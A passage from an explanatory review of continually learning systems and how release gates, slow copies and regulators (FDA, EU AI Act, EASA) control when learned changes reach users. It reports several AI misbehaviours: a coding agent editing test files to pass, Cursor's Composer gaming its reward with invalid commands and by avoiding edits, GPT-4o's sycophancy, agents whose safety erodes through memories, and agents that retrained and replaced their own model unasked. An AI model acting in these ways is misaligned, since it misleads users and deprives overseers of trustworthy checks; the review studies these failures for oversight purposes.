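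In a small example, the copy greatly slows runaway growth but doesn't stop it, just as smoothing only delays self-reinforcing drift. Suppose a network has a single weight w and estimates the value of one state as w and of the next as 2w. No reward arrives, so both values should be zero. With d = 0.9, training on the first state alone moves w towards 1.8w. If each update covers 10% of the gap, w grows by 8% per update without the copy. With a copy replaced every 10,000 updates, w grows by 80% per 10,000 updates.

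Target networks also don't slow changes in the agent's behaviour. Apart from occasional random moves, a deep Q-learning agent picks the action with the highest estimated value in its current network, so a single update can change what it does next. To slow these changes, a designer would have to use the target network, an older copy of the current one, to choose actions.

### Tests of the filter itself

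*A Robust Task-Level Control Architecture for Learned Dynamical Systems* (2025) describes the low-pass filter as "the key to decoupling adaptation from robustness". Few experiments test this claim with a learned component present. Kotek and colleagues switched on the predictor, the estimator and the filter together. O'Connell and colleagues removed the learned features from a controller that had no output filter. Dao and Le isolated the effect of a delay, but the delay was on the learner's input, not its output.

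The closest experiment is a 2011 simulation by Barton, Mishra and Xargay, in *Robust Iterative Learning Control*. A machine repeats the same movement, and a slow learner adjusts the commands after each attempt. During each attempt, either an L1 adaptive controller or a fixed PI-type controller corrects errors. Both controllers tracked well on the normal machine and tolerated a delay of 50 milliseconds. When the masses, springs and dampers were varied, the slow learner improved steadily on all six sets with the L1 controller, but on some sets it produced very large errors during learning with the fixed one. A fast loop can therefore help a slow learner by making different machines respond alike.

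Barton and colleagues also ran the L1 version with three filter bandwidths. By their analysis, a wider filter makes the slow learner less sensitive to unknown springs and dampers but reduces the stability margin. These runs varied only the filter, but they were simulated and included no unfiltered case. The L1 loop had a Γ of 50,000, so the loop's fixed limit might have helped the slow learner just as much. None of these studies made that comparison.

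A decisive experiment would use the same learner throughout, vary the output filter from narrow to almost absent, and measure the tracking error and how much delay the system tolerates. NASA's engineers did something similar on AirSTAR when they widened a filter between flights, but that aircraft had no learned model.

Simulated disturbances make such tests easier than they should be. Pan and colleagues push the drone with a constant force, while the force of a real fan depends on the drone's position and tilt. O'Connell and colleagues measured delays of 15 to 30 milliseconds in their drone's software and communications. Delays of that size could use up the whole 20-millisecond margin in Gahlawat and colleagues' simulation, although a rotation controller would normally run on faster hardware. In a more realistic simulation with a real autopilot's software, Dao and Le's controller still tracked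 better than the fixed controller, but no setting they tried kept motor activity within the limit in every run.

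## Experiments with language-model agents that keep learning

A low-pass filter can smooth the numbers a drone's controller learns, but a language-model agent mostly learns sentences and programs, and applying only part of an instruction is rarely a cautious way to apply it. Designers of these agents therefore rely mainly on gates, and where they put a gate depends on where the agent stores what it learns.

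| What changes | Earliest effect on an action | Where a gate can sit |
|---|---|---|
| Stored memories | The next step, if the agent retrieves the memory | Before the agent stores the memory, or before a retrieved memory enters the context |
| Saved scripts | The next step, if the agent runs the script | Before the agent saves the script or runs it |
| Rewritten instructions, tools or workflow | The next task or the next prompt | Before the new version replaces the old one |
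| Weights | After a training run, once someone loads the new model | Before the new model goes into service |

Agents often have no gate between learning something and acting on it. In *Evo-Memory* (2025), the agent writes a memory after each task, including whether it succeeded, and can retrieve that memory for the next task.

### Agents that never start afresh

Most tests of agents wipe the history between tasks. In *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026), agents kept their conversation and files as they worked through up to 20 phone-assistant tasks or 40 coding tasks in one session. For comparison, agents also did the same tasks in fresh sessions.

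Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 solved about as many tasks as before, but DeepSeek v4 Pro's score fell by 5.9 percentage points on average. All three models wrote 20% to 60% less output per task. On the phone-assistant tasks, the drop in output began with the second task, long before the history was too big for the context. GPT-5.4 also became less reliable at coding. Its average success rate fell by only 0.2 points, but the share of tasks it solved in all three attempts fell by 7.6 points.

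Some of the harm came from agents reusing shortcuts written for earlier tasks. One agent wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130, then reused it in later tasks. Runs using scripts with a fixed limit like this succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for runs using scripts that checked they had retrieved everything. The agents chose which kind of script to write, so the script may not explain the whole difference. A gate that inspects only written memories would miss these scripts, because what the agent learned is stored in a program on disk.

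DeepSeek v4 Pro also edited existing test files 542 times in the long coding sessions and 56 times in fresh ones. These edits made the tests fit its broad changes to the code, so the agent was altering the checks on its work.

When a session became too long, the software replaced older messages with a summary. DeepSeek's output then rose from 29% to 46% of its fresh-session level for two tasks, but its success rate did not recover. Keeping far more of the original history made all three models worse at coding, by 4.3 to 15.1 points compared with fresh sessions.

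Training with long histories helped more. A smaller model, Muse Glimmer-30B, scored 20.2 points lower on coding when it kept its history. Froger and colleagues trained it on phone-assistant tasks that followed a long earlier session, and the drop shrank to 6.0 points. The trained model still reused what it had learned, but ran tests 2.7 times per coding task instead of about 1.1. Training on the same tasks in fresh sessions left the drop at 21.9 points. An agent can therefore learn to handle its own history better without a gate, but this method changes the model before deployment.

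### Whether the learning is worth protecting

A gate between learning and acting is worth building only if what the agent learns is useful. *EvoLink-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares three versions of an agent, Reset, Frozen and Evolving, which differ in whether the agent keeps its earlier state and whether it continues to update that state after each task. The Frozen version serves the same purpose as the fixed controller that most L1 flight tests lacked.

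Across five agent systems and 19,635 scored task attempts, updates did not reliably improve later performance. No system was consistently best at both remembering facts and developing new skills. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) uses tasks with a hidden structure that an agent can discover only through experience, because otherwise a stronger model with no memory might do best. On these tasks, keeping past interactions in the context worked better than dedicated memory systems.

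An agent also has to gain from new experience without losing earlier gains. Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) test this in *AGENTCL* with two kinds of task sequence, covering coding, research and language reasoning. They design one kind so that the agent can reuse parts of earlier solutions, evidence or working methods in later tasks. In the other, which they call naive, nothing guarantees that earlier work will help.

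The naive sequences barely distinguished good memory designs from bad ones, while the reusable sequences showed more clearly which designs learned. On naive sequences and held-out test tasks, memory often helped little and sometimes made agents worse. A gate that blocked every lesson would barely reduce performance on a naive sequence, so the harm from blocking good lessons appears only on sequences where earlier work is worth reusing.

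### Safety that declines with experience

Shao and colleagues found that a coding agent refused far fewer harmful requests after building up a memory, and that safety declines from memory could be sudden. When models instead trained themselves on tasks they had generated, safety fell gradually over 200 training steps, even though the training data contained nothing openly harmful.

A customer-service agent ran for 100 rounds, with the same kind of 10-query safety test after every tenth round. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it abruptly became much less safe. In the logs, its habit of giving refunds to get good ratings began between rounds 50 and 60, when one unreasonable refund led to a high rating.

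A slow copy would leave more time to respond to the gradual decline. In the sudden case, limiting the number of new memories would not have helped much, because one incident was enough to cause the problem. A delay combined with testing could have worked. If customers had used an agent with the memory from ten rounds earlier while testers questioned one with the newest memory, the test at round 60 would have exposed the problem before the new memory reached customers.

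Reading a proposed change does not always reveal its danger. In another test, software optimised the steps that an agent followed when writing code. In the resulting process, the agent made three independent attempts, and a further step combined them into one answer. This looked harmless, but the combining step favoured more detailed solutions, including more detailed harmful ones. The agent's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%.

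Tools that agents created carried similar risks. Shao and colleagues gave agents a harmless task in which they could create a tool, then a similar task with a security risk. Across eight models, the agents behaved unsafely in an average of 65.5% of cases, either because the tool was flawed or because they used a sound tool carelessly.

Simple repairs recovered only part of the lost safety. Further safety training raised one self-trained model's safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%. For the coding agent with a memory, Shao and colleagues added an instruction to treat memories as references and decide independently. Refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, recovering 28% of what the agent had lost. The instruction changed how much the memories influenced the agent without changing the memories, so it works roughly like an output filter, but unlike a filter, it has no setting that guarantees how much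 influence remains.

### Testing a lesson before storing it

Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, built a release gate for individual memories. The agent has to write each lesson as a hypothesis that states when it applies, what to do differently, what should happen as a result and how to check it. A temporary copy of the agent then tries the lesson on three groups of tasks:

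- 8 tasks that the lesson should improve
- 16 tasks chosen to expose overgeneralisation, such as cases that look similar but need a different response
- 16 tasks that the agent can already do

By default, the lesson must raise the average score on the first group by at least 3 percentage points, fail on no more than 5% of the second, and lower the average score on the third by no more than 1 point. If the lesson fails only in certain situations, the system narrows it once and tests it again.

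In one run, the gate accepted 104 of 380 proposed lessons. It rejected another 101 that had improved performance on their target tasks but failed on 22.8% of the tasks designed to break them. A gate that tested only for improvement would have accepted those 101 lessons.

Tang and colleagues also tested the gate with parts removed. Without the second group of tasks, harmful lessons rose from 3.6% to 10.6% of those stored, and the agent's success rate on WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks, fell from 39.8% to 37.4%. The gate improved both safety and performance here because many of the lessons it blocked were simply bad. Using a language model's judgement instead of checks that a program can run lowered WebArena success further, to 36.7%.

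This kind of gate has limits. With 16 tasks, one failure is 6.25%, so a lesson has to pass all of them. A lesson that goes wrong in 10% of such cases would pass 19% of the time. Testing also takes a lot of computation. The agent can propose three lessons after each task, which means up to 120 test tasks, each run with and without the lesson. And for many jobs, such as advising a customer, no program can reliably judge whether the agent did well.

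Other designs check a memory before storing it. *MemGuard* (2026) uses only evidence the agent could see, such as error messages and the output of public tests. It labels each experience as a verified success, a verified failure or uncertain, and checks highly uncertain cases again. *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents* (2026) scores each candidate memory on five signals, including reliability and redundancy, and uses a threshold to decide whether to store it.

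*CALM* (2026) checks memories when the agent retrieves them. A rejected memory stays in storage because it may suit a later question, such as one about the past. *What to Admit and How to Present* (2026) also checks memories at the moment of use and keeps excluded ones out of the context. In uncertain cases, it lets through the user's constraints and current preferences but excludes beliefs and unverified facts. This seems sensible, since forgetting a user's allergy is usually worse than forgetting an unconfirmed rumour. A check at retrieval can also exclude a memory that was true when stored but has since become false.

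A fair test of any of these gates must measure both contamination and recall. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) defines the contamination rate as the share of stored facts that are wrong, and recall as the share of correct candidates that the gate admits. A gate that admitted one correct fact and rejected everything else would have no contamination, but the agent would learn almost nothing.

### How often an agent should update

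*SEAGym* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the speed of learning. Its experiments use an agent that rewrites its harness, the software around the model that includes its prompts, tools and memory. The agent went through the same 80 training tasks five times, updating the harness after every 10, 20, 40 or 80 tasks. The table shows how many of 55 separate test tasks it solved.

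| Tasks between updates | Completed updates | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39 | 21 | 13 |
| 20 | 20 | 22 | 27 |
| 40 | 10 | 23 | 24 |
| 80 | 5 | 23 | 14 |

Updating less often was not consistently safer. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the agent saw too little evidence per update when it updated every 10 tasks, and too much to analyse properly when it updated every 80. It processed a similar amount of text per update at every setting, so at 80 each task received much less attention. The starting agent solved between 21 and 23 tasks, so a gain of one is within the noise, and luck could explain part of the gain of five. The two large drops are less likely to be luck, because both runs also developed faults in the agent's software.

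Even under the best schedule, the agent failed badly at one point. After the fourth pass, it could solve only 6 of its 80 training tasks because an edit had broken the way it constructed messages. The fifth pass repaired this, and the agent finished with 43 tasks solved, up from 34 at the start. Anyone using the agent before the repair would have noticed the failure, even though comparing only the first and last versions would not reveal it.

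A release gate would have helped more in another run, where all the training tasks came from one exam-style benchmark. The version after the third pass solved 47.3% of the test tasks, but the final agent solved none. Keeping the earlier version in service until a later one passed the same tests would have avoided the collapse. Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, likewise found that gains built on one another only when the optimisation process itself checked for lost abilities.

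None of these experiments separates the speed of learning from the speed of acting. In the update-frequency test, each new version of the agent immediately handled the next batch, so both speeds changed together, along with the amount of evidence per update. Froger and colleagues had the agent either use its whole history or start without any. Tang and colleagues varied which lessons they let through, but not the delay before those lessons took effect.

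Tang and colleagues' design includes a setting for how strongly the agent acts on what it has learned. When a stored lesson applies, the agent follows the modified policy with a weight of 0.8 and its original policy with a weight of 0.2, much like the mixed policy that Kakade and Langford analysed. Lowering the 0.8 would weaken each lesson's effect without slowing the learner. But Tang and colleagues tuned only the gate's three thresholds and left this weight at its default. Testing several weights, or releasing lessons after 1, 10 or 50 tasks while the learner updated after every task, would show what separating learning from acting contributes on its own.

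### Small updates and large changes in behaviour

Limiting the size of each update takes less work than testing its effects. An operator could cap the number of training examples or how far the weights can move. This protects users only if small updates cause small changes in behaviour.

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on about 6,000 examples of insecure code. Some of the models then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Training on similar code did not cause this effect when the examples included a legitimate reason for the insecure code, such as a request from a security class. A limit on the number of examples would not have distinguished between the two training sets.

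Distance between weights is no better as a general guide to changes in behaviour. In many neural networks, multiplying the weights leading into a layer by 10 and dividing those leading out by 10 moves the weights a long way without changing any output. A tiny change in the weights can also make a model switch from one answer to another if it scores the two almost equally.

One possible refinement is to monitor the direction in which the weights move. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) calculated the direction that would most quickly increase a measure of misalignment, then compared it with the changes that fine-tuning had actually made, using the cosine, which is 1 for changes in the same direction and 0 for changes at right angles to it. For three fine-tuned models, the cosine was between 0.0028 and 0.0037. A first training step on harmless conversations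 had a higher cosine than the complete change that had made a model broadly misaligned, so a monitor watching for movement in that direction would have given the harmless step a higher score.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the pace of training on one narrow fine-tuning task by trying different learning schedules. They found no strong run that learned the task equally well while keeping the model's broader behaviour better aligned. The evidence comes from a single task, but it suggests that slowing the learner is a poor substitute for controlling what reaches users.

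Zhang and colleagues studied a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, as it read a test question. They found that activations recorded before fine-tuning could help predict how well aligned the model's answer would be afterwards. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that bad behaviour depends strongly on how far a question is from the fine-tuning data, as measured by activations. Its experiments covered only training on fixed examples, not reinforcement learning. Results like these could help testers decide which questions to try first after an update.

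Limits on measured behaviour have a clear advantage over limits on weight distance for agents that learn without retraining. In the memory and workflow experiments by Shao and colleagues, refusals collapsed even though the weights never changed. A limit on weight distance would have missed the problem, but a test of refusals detected it in both cases. However, none of these studies directly compares the two kinds of limit on the same updates.

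*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) fine-tuned eight models on thirteen datasets and found that a single misalignment rate captures the overall size of the change reasonably well but can hide which behaviours changed. If one of ten equally weighted behaviours goes from never misaligned to misaligned 20% of the time, the average rises by only 2 percentage points. A separate limit for each behaviour would catch this. Testers also have to distinguish a change in conduct from a loss of ability, because a model that has forgotten a fact can look as if it is lying about it. Small changes that each pass the tests can add up unnoticed unless testers compare every version with a fixed starting point.

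An agent can also pass behavioural tests by learning the wrong lesson. In a pilot run that Froger and colleagues excluded from their results, a configuration mistake left the correct solutions in the hidden history of the code. The agents found them during the early tasks, began copying them, and reached 100% success by the third task. This never happened in fresh sessions, because each reset erased the discovery. A release gate that checked only the success rate would have approved these agents, so the tests would also have to examine how the agents got their answers.

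## Deployed systems that keep learning, and the rules for approving their changes

Companies that run learning systems for millions of people have to choose how soon new data should change what users see. Their published intervals range from minutes to months. The reasons for these intervals include safety, but also network traffic and the requirements of the training method.

### A recommender that updates by the minute

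*Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a recommendation system that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, built for jobs such as ranking short videos and choosing advertisements. Most of the model consists of embeddings, which are lists of numbers, one for each user, video or other item. The rest is a neural network that turns embeddings into predictions, such as whether a user will click. A click changes only the few embeddings it involves but slightly changes the whole network.

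ByteDance keeps two copies of the model. One group of servers runs the learner, which trains on users' actions as they arrive. Another group runs the acting policy, which answers requests. Every minute or so, the training servers send the second group the embeddings that have changed since the last transfer. They send the network's weights once a day, when traffic is lowest.

This is a slow copy, and ByteDance can change either interval without changing the learner. It chose the intervals to save bandwidth and memory. The production models take up several terabytes, which is too much to send every minute. If 100,000 users and items change in a minute and each has 1,024 numbers, sending only their embeddings takes about 400 megabytes. The network changes slowly enough that Liu and colleagues noticed no loss from serving day-old weights. Users therefore get predictions from new embeddings and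 an older network, a combination that never existed on the training servers.

Liu and colleagues tested how much the update interval matters by training a model on five days of recorded advertisement data, then replaying the next two days while updating the serving copy at different intervals. They measured AUC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen clicked advertisement above a randomly chosen unclicked one. AUC was about 79.4% without updates, 79.66% with updates every five hours, 79.78% with updates every hour and 79.80% with updates every half hour.

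They conclude that the interval should be as short as possible, but going from an hour to half an hour gained only 0.02 points. The gain was much larger in a week-long test on a live advertising model, where AUC was 14% to 18% higher each day with continuous training than with batch training, but that test didn't compare short intervals with each other. The replay also used clicks people had already made, so it could not show the feedback described in performative prediction, in which a model changes the data it later learns from.

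Liu and colleagues do not describe any quality test that updates must pass between the training servers and the users. A burst of fake clicks on a video could therefore start to affect recommendations within minutes. The closest thing to a safeguard is a rule that an item must appear a certain number of times before it gets an embedding. The rule saves memory, but anyone faking clicks could satisfy it by faking more.

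ByteDance saves a snapshot of the training servers every day so it can recover when a machine breaks. With 1,000 machines and a failure rate of 0.01% per machine per day, one fails about every ten days, losing up to a day's learning about 15,000 of 15 million daily users. Liu and colleagues found that this loss hardly affects quality. But to remove a false lesson that had spread through the model, ByteDance would have to restore all 1,000 machines and lose up to a day's learning about every user.

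### Training on users' reactions

The code editor Cursor predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing Tab. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company trains the model on these decisions. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for a suggestion is

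0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the size of the edit and on whether it leads to further suggestions.

The model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed for the same amount of work. Most of the improvement came from making fewer unwanted suggestions.

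Each cycle of release and data collection took 1.5 to 2 hours, and the training method required this speed. The method estimates how a small change to the model would affect its reward, and the estimate is correct only for data from the version being changed. After every training step, the company therefore has to release the new version to users before it can take the next step. If the deployed copy were updated less often than the learner, the estimates would be wrong, because the learner would be training on the behaviour of a model it no longer resembles. An operator who wants a week of testing between versions has to slow the learner down as well, or use a method that corrects for old data.

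The model handled over 400 million requests a day, or roughly 25 to 33 million per cycle. If all users get each version, a bad one could affect that many requests before the next version replaces it. Jackson and colleagues mention no tests before release. For this product the risk is modest, since a bad suggestion does nothing unless the programmer accepts it.

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, edits files and runs commands itself, so its mistakes can do more damage. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a longer update cycle of about five hours, which Cursor introduced in 2026. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' sessions with the current version, turns the users' reactions into rewards and adjusts the model's weights. It then runs the new version on several sets of test tasks and releases it if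 it finds no significant regressions. In comparisons between groups of users, the improved model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

Composer also learned to earn reward without doing better work. The company was discarding examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so it learned to avoid the penalty for failure by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it did not write. Its rate of editing fell until the company noticed and changed the reward.

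Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are more common in training on real use but also harder to get away with, because real users want their problems solved, while a benchmark only records a score. Each trick therefore amounts to a bug report. That is a fair argument for noticing problems after release. But the model learned these habits from live sessions, so versions with at least the beginnings of them must have passed the tests and reached users. With the broken commands, users' annoyance could not correct the model either, because the training discarded those sessions.

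A regression test that compares each version with the last can also miss a gradual change, such as a system becoming slightly more hesitant with each release. In the earlier example of a lenient gate, performance fell to 61% of its starting level over 50 releases, which would take about ten days at five hours per release. There would be no obvious version to restore, and the post doesn't describe a procedure for restoring one.

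### The update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI released updates much less often and tested them more thoroughly, and in April 2025 a bad one still got through. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account. The model was GPT-4o, which then ran ChatGPT. In about a year the company had released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. Before a launch, a new version went through these checks:

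- Automated tests of its mathematics, coding, conversation and personality.
- Conversations with experienced staff, who judged whether it felt right to use.
- Safety tests that could block a launch. Most covered harm by malicious users, and some covered high-stakes subjects such as suicide.
- For versions that might have dangerous new abilities, tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, along with deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave.
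- A trial with a small number of users, which compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences and their usage with those for the old version.

The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act impulsively.

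None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had research under way on related problems. The automated tests looked good, and users in the trial liked the model. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the test and trial results and launched it.

This gate failed partly because it relied on users' approval, which training had also rewarded. Thomas and colleagues' gate requires fresh test data, but fresh data can't correct a measure that rewards the wrong behaviour. A larger trial would have made OpenAI more confident in its mistake. The expert testers were the only check that caught the problem, probably because they judged the model against the company's written principles as well as their own enjoyment.

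The withdrawal took several days:

| Date (2025) | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI begins releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | The update reaches all users |
| Sunday 27 April | The company concludes that the behaviour is unacceptable, and late that night changes the standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation |
| Monday 28 April | The return to the previous version begins and takes about 24 hours |

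Changing the instructions was a quick partial remedy, and the full rollback took longer because the company wanted to keep the service stable. The company could restore the old model because it had kept the weights, but this could not undo anything people had done on the newer model's advice over the weekend.

OpenAI said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was only impressions it could not quantify. It also added tests for sycophancy and planned, in some cases, an optional early trial for users who want to give detailed feedback. The sycophancy tests address the specific problem that earlier checks missed. Letting a tester's unease stop a launch can catch other kinds of problems too, though it will also delay some good updates.

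Releasing an update in stages limits the damage while a fault remains undetected. If 1% of users have the new version, they suffer about 1% of the harm it would do if everyone had it. The first stage can also reveal faults, but it may miss rare ones. If a version causes serious harm in one conversation in 100,000, there is a 37% chance that a first stage of 100,000 conversations will include no such case. Even if one occurs, someone has to recognise that the new version caused it. The April fault, by contrast, was common enough for a small trial to contain plenty of examples, but those examples improved the model's results in the trial.

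### Memories that no release contains

Assistants such as ChatGPT also store memories about each user. These memories can change the assistant's behaviour as soon as the next conversation, without the company releasing a new model. Before launch, the company can test the model alone and with some sample memories, but not with the memories each user will accumulate.

OpenAI reported that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect. This concern resembles the one from the memory experiments, where agents became less safe without any change to their weights. For example, a user who once welcomed reassurance may keep getting it in a later conversation where a warning would be more useful.

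Undoing a change to memory also works differently from rolling back a model. When OpenAI introduced memory in 2024, users could view what ChatGPT had saved, delete individual memories or switch the feature off. This gives finer control than replacing a model for everyone, but users must first suspect that a memory is causing the problem. And when a company returns to an older model, notes saved while the faulty version was in use remain unless someone deletes them too.

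The published arrangements differ widely:

| System | From new data to changed behaviour | Tests in between | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monolith, embeddings | About a minute | None described | Daily snapshots, made for machine failures |
| Monolith, network | Up to a day | None described | The same snapshots |
| Cursor's suggestions | 1.5 to 2 hours | None described | None described |
| Cursor's agent | About 5 hours | Sets of test tasks | None described |
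| ChatGPT's model in 2024–25 | Roughly every two months | Automated tests, expert use, safety tests, small trial | Previous version, restored in about a day |
| ChatGPT's memory | Next conversation | Tests of the model, not of each user's notes | Users delete notes |

### Counting failures without counting successes

OpenAI's account shows that a gate failed and that the company took about two days after full release to recognise it. Estimating how often such gates succeed would also require knowing how many bad versions they stopped. If the April update was one of the five and the other four were sound, treating them as a random sample would give a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate of 0.5% to 72%. That rate is per release, so it is weak evidence of how well the gate catches bad versions. The public record would be the same whether the gate had stopped 99 bad versions and missed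 one, or had missed the only bad version it ever tested.

Cursor's post describes two tricks that the company caught, but it also omits how many versions failed the tests and how many tricks went unnoticed. Tang and colleagues, by contrast, could report what their memory gate contributed because they recorded every rejected lesson and why it failed. Operators could publish similar logs without revealing much about their models.

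The public cases also over-represent faults that users can see. Millions of people noticed within days that ChatGPT had become too flattering, but a model that had become slightly worse at warning people about drug interactions could stay in service much longer. Two days is therefore a poor guide to how fast companies catch faults in general.

An approval gate also protects only against changes that pass through it. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026) describes controlled experiments in which coding agents doing routine maintenance sometimes retrained and replaced the model they ran on, although nobody had told them to train anything.

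### Approving a list of future changes to a medical device

In some industries, an outside body helps decide which changes a company may release. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a manufacturer to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. For software that retrains every month, this could mean an application every month. In December 2022, Congress allowed the agency to approve a list of future changes along with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. The list and the rules for carrying it out are called a predetermined change control plan.

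FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out what a plan for an AI device should contain. The agency issued the current version on 18 August 2025, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens, and FDA's own summary (2025) gives the same three parts:

- **Description of the changes.** Each planned change should be specific enough to test, and the 2024 text recommends including only a limited number. The manufacturer says how often it expects to update, whether software or a person will make the change, and whether every device will change in the same way or each will adapt to its own hospital or patient.
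- **Protocol for making them.** This covers the data, the retraining method, the tests with their pass marks, and how updates will reach users. The test data should be independent of the training data and generally come from different sites.
- **Assessment of the impact.** The manufacturer sets out the benefits and risks of the changes and how it will reduce the risks.

The plan for a hypothetical program that flags possible strokes on brain scans could let the manufacturer retrain it every three months on scans from the hospitals that use it. Each new version would have to find at least 90% of strokes in scans from hospitals that contributed no training data. The plan could also cover scans from a new model of scanner, with a separate test. The manufacturer would need a new application to make the program look for tumours, because a plan has to keep the device within its intended use. The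 approval covers only changes that the manufacturer can describe in advance, with a test for each.

The FDA says it will consider plans for software that updates itself, though it recognises that they are more complex. It suggests that manufacturers limit how far automatic updates can go. Such a limit could apply to the system's actions or to the model itself.

The guidance is not binding, but an approved plan has legal force. If a manufacturer makes a listed change without following the protocol, the device will generally be adulterated and misbranded under the law, and FDA can go to court to have it seized or its sale stopped. OpenAI's staff could weigh good numbers against an uneasy feeling and decide either way, but a manufacturer with a plan has less discretion to release a version, because it cannot do so under the plan if the version misses a pass mark.

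The plan would not have helped with the April update if it had listed the tests OpenAI actually used, because the update passed them. The FDA process adds a reviewer from outside the company who can ask, before the first update, what the tests leave out.

The US rules also guard against gradual decline. Many devices reach the market because the manufacturer shows that they are substantially equivalent to an older one. If the older device has a change plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version that FDA cleared before any changes under the plan. A later version can become the standard only after FDA has cleared it in a new application. This keeps a series of small unreviewed changes from lowering the standard for the next device, much as a fixed baseline does for a learned policy.

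Such a list makes some repairs slower. Cursor changed its agent's reward when it discovered that the agent was avoiding edits. Under an FDA plan, the reward would presumably be part of the retraining method, and the agency expects that most changes to an approved plan will need a new application. The manufacturer would have to stop updating or keep the old version in service while it waited. That delay is reasonable for a device that detects strokes, but would be hard to justify for a tool that suggests the next line of code.

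### Learning after release under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that score loan applicants. Article 43, as adopted in 2024, requires such a system to pass a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements, and to undergo another after any substantial modification. If the system keeps learning after deployment, a change does not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the time of the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

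The Act differs from the US approach mainly in who examines the list of planned changes. For most stand-alone high-risk uses, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so no outside body has to agree to the changes before the system goes on sale, though authorities can ask for the documentation later. A provider could be tempted to describe its changes so broadly that almost any update would fit, and Article 43 does not limit the number of changes or require a separate test for each.

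Article 15 requires developers of high-risk systems that learn after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the data the system later takes in, and to take measures against any feedback loops that remain. This applies to the bank example from performative prediction, in which high interest rates help cause the defaults the bank predicted. The Article sets no threshold like the one in Perdomo and colleagues' theorem, so developers have to judge for themselves what "as far as possible" requires. Giving some randomly chosen applicants a standard rate would be one way to show that they had tried to reduce the risk.

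These provisions have not yet taken effect. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) identifies that law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, and the law firm Cooley reports that it entered into force on 27 July 2026. The high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for systems built into products, according to the leasing industry federation Leaseurope. So no one has yet seen how providers will write their lists or how strictly authorities will read them.

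The Act's list of high-risk uses, as adopted, does not include recommending videos or helping programmers, so Monolith and Cursor's agent would not need a list of planned changes just because they learn from their users.

### Frozen models in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has taken the most cautious approach. The second issue of its Concept Paper, published in 2024, gives guidance on machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. It covers only models that finish learning before approval and stay frozen in service, so it has no list of what a model may learn in operation. An airline or manufacturer can still collect data in flight and retrain the model on the ground, but the new version must be approved as a change to the design.

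EASA is now turning the guidance into more formal specifications. It published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 (Czech CAA, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). The proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, and Unmanned Airspace reports that EASA plans to extend the framework to reinforcement learning later. EASA has also released a third issue of the Concept Paper for comment, which discusses reinforcement learning and advanced automation in which a person may not be present.

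Approval rules can include reinforcement learning without allowing aircraft to learn in flight. An engineer can train a policy by trial and error in a simulator, then freeze it and submit it for approval.

The AI Act affects aviation indirectly. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* describes the rulemaking as a response to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include Article 15's duty to control feedback loops. Article 43's exemption for planned changes is in a different part of the Act, so aviation could end up with the duty before it has any equivalent of the exemption.

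| Regulator or law | Learned changes allowed without a new approval | Who examines them in advance | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | Those in the plan, if they pass its tests | FDA | In use, with guidance from August 2025 |
| EU AI Act | Those the provider set out at the first assessment | For most stand-alone uses, the provider | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EASA guidance | None in service | EASA approves each frozen version | First detailed proposal in November 2025 |

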